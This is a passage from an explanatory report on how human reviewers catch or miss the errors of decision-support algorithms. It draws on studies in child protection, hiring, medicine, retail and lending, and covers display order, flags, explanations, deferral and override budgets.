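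The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, so the improvement must have come from choosing different families. Children whose reports were dismissed suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score (0.06 standard deviations, *p* < 0.1). Since the agency didn't investigate these families, the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising safe children. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, and 6% when it did not.

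Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A child with a high score may already have an open case, so another visit might achieve little. With the tool, teams wrote more in their notes about who had custody and about what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation.

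This is good evidence that the tool improved the teams' decisions, but the trial did not directly test whether the teams made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because the law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children whom only the teams investigated would have been no worse off without an investigation. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the tool did better than this best case for the rule, but the difference was within the margin of error.

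A rule that ignores the caller's allegation is also a weak benchmark. We can't tell from the trial how the teams would compare with a system that also used the allegation.

Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. These results rest on few cases, since only 170 children in the trial were Black and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23. The score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out. If both results are right, combining the tool with the teams' judgment reduced the teams' bias against Black children and the tool's bias against Hispanic and low-income children.

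### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

In child protection, researchers observed a tool that the agency was trying to make useful. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead built a system that discriminates, to test whether reviewers would stop it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

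The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and, in a second task, received money and chose how much to return to a lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done at adding, or how much that person had repaid.

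About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, only the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, which was discriminatory, decisions favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They gave both little weight, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that person two steps higher. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

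The professionals therefore failed in both directions, accepting some biased advice and rejecting much of the fair advice. The same small amount of adherence can explain both. Suppose an employer chooses between 100 pairs of equally good applicants, one German and one Italian in each, and picks the German 60 times when deciding alone. A fair AI would recommend the German in 50 pairs, and a biased AI in all 100. If the employer's final decisions give a weight of 20% to the AI:

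Germans chosen with the fair AI = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

Germans chosen with the biased AI = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68

The fair AI removes only two of the ten extra choices of Germans, while the biased AI adds eight more. More trust would help with the fair AI but do harm with the biased one. To avoid both failures, the employer would have to trust the fair AI more than the biased one. The participants did not do this, even though they knew which one they had.

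Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion and conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. These preferences influenced decisions about as much with either AI as without one, so the AI did not strengthen people's prejudices. The experiment was artificial, with payments of a few euros and no job interviews or CVs. In 13 follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

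### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

The professionals in that experiment had no more information about the applicants than the AI. Clinicians usually know much more about a patient than a single prediction contains, but they too can follow a biased model. In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Every case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

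Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased.

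Clinicians were still right in about 62% of those cases, so they did not follow the biased model blindly. But bad advice lowered their accuracy far more than good advice raised it. If the same effects held in practice, AI advice would do more harm than good once about one prediction in five was biased in this way. However, the cases were written summaries, and a clinician with a real patient could order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked.

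### What successful reviewers had

The hotline workers and the clinicians both had information that should have helped them reject bad advice, yet only the hotline workers rejected most of it. The studies differ in too many ways to prove why, but they suggest several conditions under which reviewers catch errors.

To catch an algorithm's errors, reviewers need useful information that the algorithm lacks, and they need to know that it lacks it. The Colorado county deliberately kept the new allegation out of the score and told workers what the score covered. When a team heard a serious allegation about a family with a low score, it knew the score did not reflect that allegation. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were given the same six facts as the AI, so when they overrode it, they could only be weighing those facts differently.

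The error also has to be noticeable to the reviewer. A low score looks odd beside a long file of earlier reports, but a prediction of pneumonia in an 82-year-old with breathing trouble looks reasonable. A clinician would have to see many such predictions together to notice that age was influencing the model. Reviewers may also find it easier to disregard a flag that describes a risk than an instruction to act.

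De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers succeeded partly because they had time to inspect the records, and they cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. In Colorado, nearly all the reduction in harm came from reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those were probably the harder cases, though, so the result doesn't show that longer discussions would have improved decisions on the others.

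People who never learn how their decisions turned out can't tell good overrides from bad ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained about this lack of feedback and asked for guidance on when to override. An Allegheny caseworker described a case where feedback helped. Investigators had just visited a family and found the parents were coping well when an anonymous caller repeated the original complaint. The tool still gave a high score, but the caseworker knew the result of the visit. Practice alone may not be enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds.

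Finally, reviewers can correct a bias only if they don't share it. A German manager who prefers German applicants will see nothing wrong with an AI that ranks them higher. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people followed the discriminatory AI more often when it matched their preferences. In Allegheny, the racial gap in workers' decisions was already much smaller than the gap in the score, so their judgement reduced the effect of the score's bias.

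Adding a second reviewer may help when the first shares the algorithm's bias, but reviewers with the same prejudice would still miss the same errors. In Allegheny a caseworker and a supervisor consider each report, and in Colorado the whole team has to agree. Grimon and Mills found that the tool narrowed some disparities more in larger teams, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

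## What the reviewer is shown, and when

Reviewers catch more of an algorithm's errors when they can see what it missed, so an institution may get better overrides by changing the display or the order of work. Many designs make people follow the algorithm more, or less, in every case. People who follow it more reject less right advice but accept more wrong advice, and the reverse happens when they follow it less, so the result depends on how often the algorithm is right. A better design has to help people tell right advice from wrong, or avoid relying on their ability to do so.

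### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some systems hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. This is meant to stop her from accepting wrong answers, since someone who has already examined the case is less likely to anchor on the AI. But she may anchor on her own answer instead and reject good advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) examined how the timing of AI output affected 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI output listed a confidence level for each finding, with a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it after recording their diagnoses, which they could then revise.

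| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on findings that experts seldom dispute, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on findings that experts seldom dispute, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Share of images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

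Reviewers who decided before seeing the AI's advice were somewhat less misled by wrong advice, but they also benefited somewhat less from correct advice. All the accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present and marking everything absent would have scored 93%. The order made the most difference for findings that didn't need urgent care, while for critical findings the two groups agreed with the AI's flags about equally often.

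The radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which is about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with it. Many hardly looked at the AI's output when it appeared. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so the extra step didn't slow the work down. The radiologists who saw the output at once seem to have taken disagreement more seriously. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. They also agreed with one another slightly more, so showing the output at once may make decisions more consistent.

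In a 2026 experiment, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's answer ended up closer to the AI than doctors who had its output from the start. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders and then revised their answers after seeing those of the AI, called PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three trainees had PULSE's output from the start. The doctor was right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse, in only 6% to 15% of cases for doctors who decided first, compared with 12% to 37% for the others. Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for doctors who decided first and 45% to 62% for the others.

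One possible reason is the difference in skill between the reviewers and the AI. PULSE was right in 57% of cases and junior specialists working alone in 35%, so the specialists had good reason to switch when they saw its answer. The veterinary radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI and would have had to reopen a long list of findings. Different doctors used the two workflows, and the groups were small, so the result may also reflect who was in each group.

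The largest test of order comes from a study of skin images that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care doctors. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's prediction. Others saw it first, decided, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden. Once everyone had the same information, the order made no detectable difference to accuracy among the public or the doctors. Everett and colleagues' trial with GPT-4 also found similar scores in the two orders.

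Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, because the AI-first groups contained more people who were never right when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Each participant also saw only two or three wrong predictions, and people can get those cases wrong without deferring to the AI. Without AI, the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so they would have missed both of two cases about 78% of the time.

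Whether or not it improves accuracy, recording a first judgement also shows the institution which decisions the AI changed. If the right answers later become known, the institution can count how many of those changes were improvements.

### A recommendation or a flag

Institutions can also try to keep reviewers from accepting wrong advice by changing its wording. The advice can be a recommendation of what to do, or a flag that reports a risk and leaves the choice of action to the reviewer. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Their instructions were to call the police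 only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or Black and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants decided alone. The others had advice from a language model that was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. One version of the advice was to call the police, and the other flagged the call for risk of violence. Both versions conveyed the same information because the instructions linked calling the police to violence.

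The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group divided by the odds for the other, so 1 means equal treatment. A ratio of 1.54 would mean, for example, calling the police for 40% of Black men and 30% of white men.

| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
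| Non-experts, Black compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant disparities. Clinicians were about as susceptible to them as non-experts. Adam and colleagues stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more cautious, so the absence of bias without AI may not hold in real calls.

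The flags worked by influencing decisions less, so a hospital with a good model would lose much of its benefit by switching to them. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, whether the model was biased or not. An unbiased flag raised the odds by only 57%, and a biased one had no detectable effect. Among non-experts, neither kind of flag had a detectable effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the model raised them implausibly often. If so, the clinicians were telling good advice from bad, but the difference between the two kinds of flag could be due to chance. The calls had no right answers, so the experiment measured equal treatment, not accuracy.

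Kentucky's judges also changed their bail decisions when a law added a recommendation to risk levels that most of them already knew. But flags can have a large effect too. In the X-ray study, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 48% of findings as present when its confidence was just above the 60% threshold for a red triangle, and 20% when it was just below. The radiologists had to say whether a finding was present, so a triangle amounted to a direct answer and worked much like a recommendation.

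Some people like flags, apart from any effect on accuracy, because recommending an action requires judging which errors are worse, and a system that only describes the case leaves that judgement to a person. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophy paper, cautions that descriptive systems are not value-free either. For example, whoever sets the threshold for a flag decides how many false alarms to accept for each additional detection.

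### Explanations

Developers add explanations hoping that people will recognise bad reasoning, which would reduce both kinds of error. In the skin study, some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Members of the public judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten. The table shows, in percentage points, how much seeing the AI's output changed participants' accuracy.

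| What the public saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If all errors count equally, the explanations improve accuracy overall when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so the written explanations had the highest average accuracy, although the overall differences between formats could be due to chance. Counting errors equally favours the AI, because most of the improvement came from recognising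 harmless moles, and a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless check.

GPT-4V wrote reasons to support whatever prediction it received. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. The mole did look somewhat uneven, so an untrained person had little reason to doubt the diagnosis. When the AI was right, people trusted even poor written explanations more than poor heat maps or poorly matched images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

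The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each image. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly reduced the doctors' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, attributes this to clinicians checking the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind.

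That may be true, but the doctors were seldom right on their own, so bad advice had few correct answers to change. They also rejected much good advice. The AI was right about 80% of the time, but the assisted doctors included the right disease in their top three answers in only about 60% of cases. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence for the value of training. The students followed the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

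Written explanations helped the doctors judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, even if the explanation doesn't improve her first answer.

### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

If reviewers can't recognise wrong advice, software could try to hide it from them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a second model, an *auditor*, to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. The software hid those predictions, leaving the clinician to decide alone.

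Brown and colleagues simulated how clinicians would respond to AI predictions, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One task was to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and the other was to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records. Brown and colleagues assumed that clinicians would always accept warnings about certain patients, such as the elderly, accept one in five of the other warnings, and never accept a prediction that a patient was healthier than they had thought.

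The scores below give the chance that a patient who had the bad outcome would be rated as higher risk than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Brown and colleagues tried three auditors, and the last column shows the best.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians see all advice | Clinicians see filtered advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
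| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding some of the AI's advice worked better than showing all of it when clinicians were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. It produced the best score of all in only one of the four settings. Hiding advice does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate, because the auditor also hides correct advice. When the researchers replaced the AI with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time, hiding advice lowered the triage score at Vanderbilt from 0.941 to 0.842.

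In the simulation with the realistic AI, filtering usually reduced differences in error rates by race, age and gender compared with showing everything. Filtering could leave one group without the benefit of the AI's advice if an auditor learned that the AI is less accurate for that group and hid most of its advice about them, but this did not happen in the simulation.

The simulated clinicians could not react to the filter, which may be the biggest difference from a real hospital. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians might ignore advice that appears only sometimes. If they knew the software removed doubtful predictions, they might instead trust the remaining ones too much.

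### Advice designed around the person's response

An algorithm could also give the recommendation that leads to the best final decision, even if another is more likely to be right. Suppose ten job applicants look identical to an algorithm, and six would be good workers. Those six are the four engineers and two of the others. The manager knows who the engineers are, but the algorithm doesn't.

| Recommendation for all ten | Right decisions if the manager always follows it | Right decisions if the manager always hires engineers and otherwise follows it |
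|---|---|---|
| Hire | 6 | 6 |
| Don't hire | 4 | 8 |

For a group of candidates that includes engineers, "hire" is the more accurate recommendation, but "don't hire" is more useful to a manager who already knows to hire the engineers and will override it for them. A "hire" recommendation would add nothing to what she knows about the engineers and would mislead her about the other candidates.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew the applicants' roles, and the algorithm had their personality types. A chart showed all participants how role and personality type together determined which applicants were good. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of sales applicants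 and 40% of communications applicants.

Participants without an algorithm made the right decision 69.5% of the time. An algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible raised this to 76.2%, about the same as the 76% it could have achieved alone. A second algorithm left the engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway, and raised accuracy to 81.6%, achieving complementarity. Participants overrode the second algorithm more often (25.6% of the time, compared with 19.7%), which was a sign that the design was working.

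Another version also withheld recommendations where the role alone was a good enough guide. A perfectly logical player would have done best with this version, but real participants scored 80.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the score with the simpler design. McLaughlin and Spiess think overly complex advice may make people perform worse.

The approach can reduce both kinds of error, but it depends on predicting people's responses correctly. In the example above, a manager who always follows the advice would make four right decisions instead of six. People also need to understand what the algorithm leaves out. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 answered at least one question about it incorrectly, and the benefits were clearer among those who made no mistakes.

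The researchers also knew exactly what information participants had, which a real employer would not. When this information is unknown, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on people's past unassisted decisions to find where they tend to make mistakes. The redesigned algorithm relies on people to correct it, so comparing their decisions with the algorithm's own would make their judgement look better than it is. An institution evaluating overrides should instead compare those decisions with those of the most accurate algorithm it could have used.

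### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

All the designs so far leave one person to weigh the AI's answer against their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The design mainly targets wrong rejection, because one person who undervalues the AI can no longer overrule it alone.

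For yes-or-no decisions, let *p* be the share of cases that each person gets right and *a* the share that the AI gets right. If their errors are independent:

accuracy of the tree = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 88%. Among 1,000 cases:

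| First person | AI | Cases | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 704 | 704 |
| Right | Wrong | 96 | 77 |
| Wrong | Right | 176 | 141 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 922 |

The tree is right 92% of the time, more often than the person or the AI alone. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person reviews only 272 cases.

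The calculation assumes that cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for people. In practice, a blurred image or a misleading symptom can fool both the AI and people. The next table keeps the same average accuracies but divides the 1,000 cases into clear and hard ones. Errors are independent within each group.

| | Cases | Each person right | AI right | Tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
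| Clear | 800 | 90% | 95% | 98.1% |
| Hard | 200 | 40% | 60% | 44.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 88% | 87.4% |

The tree's accuracy falls from 92% to about 87%, slightly below the AI alone. In the hard cases, the first person and the AI often agree on the wrong answer, so nobody consults the second person. When they disagree, the second person is wrong more often than right.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They simulated the tree by pairing judgements that people had made without AI. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45. Where people with advice had done worse than the AI alone, the tree narrowed the gap.

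The gain came from how each method handled disagreements.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right decisions, person with AI advice | Right decisions, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People with advice usually kept their first answer, which fits the underweighting that researchers found among radiologists. This avoided errors when the AI was wrong but caused more when it was right. Per 100 cases, the tree resolved about 21 disagreements correctly, and people with advice about 17.5. The last column also shows that the second person and the AI shared errors, because the second person was right much less often when the AI was wrong. If their errors were independent, the second person would have been right about equally often in both rows.

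Explanations did not close the gap. Across 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its answer, the tree did better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was close to guessing and could improve little.

The tree's main drawback is the extra labour, since a second person had to decide between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, whose time is scarce, and found larger gains when the second person was one of the better performers. However, they compared the tree with a single person who had AI advice. An institution with a second person available could also have them check the first person's overrides, and the study doesn't show which arrangement would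 be better.

Nobody in the ten datasets acted as a tiebreaker. In a hospital, a senior doctor who received only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which of them had said what, so the senior doctor's judgement would not be fully independent. The tree also limits overrides as well as changing what reviewers see, because the first doctor could no longer override the AI on their own.

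## Limits on who may override and how often

Besides adding a tiebreaker, institutions can limit overrides by allowing them only for certain kinds of case, rationing them, making them take more effort, or reserving them for people with a good record. If all errors count equally, a limit raises accuracy only when it stops more wrong overrides than right ones, so the institution needs some idea of which overrides are likely to be right.

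### Where overrides help in retail and lending

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Past sales are probably a better guide to a mature product than to a growing one, so merchants had more to add about the growing ones. The retailer might do best to allow overrides only for growing products.

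Jen Choi and three colleagues studied stocking decisions at a car parts retailer and describe the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was right. Managers made the right decision 53% of the time. Based on these figures, following every recommendation would have been right about 81% of the time.

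Managers' judgement improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand, but managers hardly concentrated their overrides on these products. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and less than 6% higher for parts with volatile demand. Managers also gave in to pressure from independent store owners, who preferred to hold less stock. They reduced stock in 37% of their overrides for independent stores, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and the reductions for independent stores often removed products that would have sold.

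In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit. Credit2B, a credit-scoring company on whose advisory board Costello serves, gave each supplier a recommended credit limit for each customer. Half of the suppliers also got a slider to raise or lower the limit based on their own expertise. Their departures from the recommendations grew by 18% more than those of the other suppliers.

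The suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably. The improvement came only from very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media pages. For other private firms and for public companies, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales, so some of their apparent errors may have been deliberate.

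Sutherland notes in *Technology is changing lending* (2021) that suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less and has no algorithm-alone baseline. Its main result still agrees with later evidence from small-business loans. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when decisions relied on soft information (facts that are hard to put in a database), and less when their own interests could conflict with the lender's.

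### Passing some cases to a person

An institution can build such differences into the workflow through *deferral*, in which an algorithm decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea to work in 1970 on systems that could decline to make a prediction at a fixed cost. Modern versions also estimate how well the person would do. The rule is to pass a case on if:

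person's expected error + cost of the person's time < algorithm's expected error

The cost of review time has to be measured in the same units as the cost of errors. If a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £20, each review costs as much as a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a wrong decision.

| Case | Algorithm's expected error | Person's expected error | Person's error plus time | Who decides |
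|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3% | 2% | 4% | Algorithm |
| Unusual, and the person has relevant facts | 20% | 10% | 12% | Person |
| Unusual, and the person has no relevant facts | 30% | 35% | 37% | Algorithm |

The last row shows why an institution shouldn't simply give people every case that is difficult for the algorithm. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to a machine or a human underwriter. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, and more complex loans accounted for much of the gap. A lender that sent its complex applications to these underwriters would have given them the cases where they did badly compared with the machine.

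Most research on deferral has used simulated people, according to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026). That paper adds an option in which the system passes a case to a person and also decides whether to show them the AI's advice.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot of Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, led a breast screening trial of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI classified some mammograms as low risk, and the new procedure treated these as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard double reading, according to the abstract published by the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency.

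Every mammogram also went through standard reading, so the researchers could see what the AI procedure missed. Together, the two procedures found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that only standard reading found 24 of them and only the AI procedure found 54. Standard reading therefore found 198 in total, and the AI procedure found 228.

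The AI procedure found more cancers. The additional ones must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, because the low-risk mammograms they skipped couldn't lead to a diagnosis. These unread mammograms contained 11 of the 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams, a three-dimensional form of mammography, where the AI may need a stricter threshold.

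AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of the mammograms went unread, so roughly one in 1,900 of the unread mammograms contained a cancer that standard reading caught. Radiologists would have needed about 3,800 readings to find each of these cancers. Whether that is worth their time depends on how many radiologists a country has and what else they could do. The calculation leaves out cancers that both procedures missed.

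Deferral can reduce workload while every mammogram is still read. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared several workflows, three of which combined fewer second readings by humans with an additional AI check. These three workflows raised cancer detection by 8.5% to 9.4%, called back 2.9% to 5.6% fewer women and cut workload by 33% to 36%. They were the best of many combinations, so their advantage may be smaller in new clinics.

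### A fixed number of exceptions

An institution that can't tell in advance which cases deserve an exception can instead limit the number of exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines how a person should use a fixed number of overrides. In its model, a housing place becomes available in each period and two households need it. The default policy gives it to the household that is worse off. A caseworker can override the policy if the other household would benefit more, and the gain is the difference between the two benefits. The gain is zero if the worse-off household would benefit more.

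The caseworker knows the gain in the present case but not in later ones. The best rule is to override if:

gain now ≥ expected gains later with *k* overrides − expected gains later with *k* − 1 overrides

Here *k* is the number of overrides left. The right-hand side is the threshold, which is the value of saving an override. It rises as overrides run out and falls as fewer cases remain. With one override for two cases, it equals the expected gain from the second case.

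Suppose a caseworker has three overrides for ten cases. Each case has a 50% chance of no gain, a 40% chance of a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of a gain of 10. We can calculate the thresholds by working backwards from the last case.

| Case | Gain | Overrides left | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.12 | Save |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.02 | Save |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.91 | Save |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.74 | Override |
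| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.16 | Save |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.90 | Save |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 1.52 | Override |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 2.70 | Save |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1.80 | Override |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | – | None left |

The total gain is 14. A caseworker who used the overrides on cases 1, 2 and 4, the first three with any gain, would have gained only 6. Over many sets of ten cases, the threshold rule gains 12.7 on average, compared with 10.6 for a caseworker who always overrides the first three cases with any gain.

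Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same amount, such as 100, doesn't change how often the caseworker should override, because the thresholds rise by the same factor. The frequency depends instead on how the gains vary. If a few cases have enormous gains, as when a place averts an immediate danger, the caseworker should wait for them, but there is less reason to wait when most gains are similar.

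In this model, limiting overrides never improves decisions, because the caseworker is never wrong about what an override would gain. A caseworker with unlimited overrides would gain 18 on average. Pokharel and colleagues assume a limit because housing places and managers' attention are scarce. An institution that sets a limit to improve accuracy must share Dawes, Faust and Meehl's view that people make too many exceptions.

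Suppose the table shows the gains the caseworker expects, and each override expected to gain 2 actually does 1 unit of harm. Overriding in all five cases with an expected gain would produce a total of 10 − 4 = 6. With three overrides, the patient caseworker would get 10 − 2 = 8, and the impatient one would get −3, which is worse than never overriding. A budget therefore helps only if people save it for their best exceptions.

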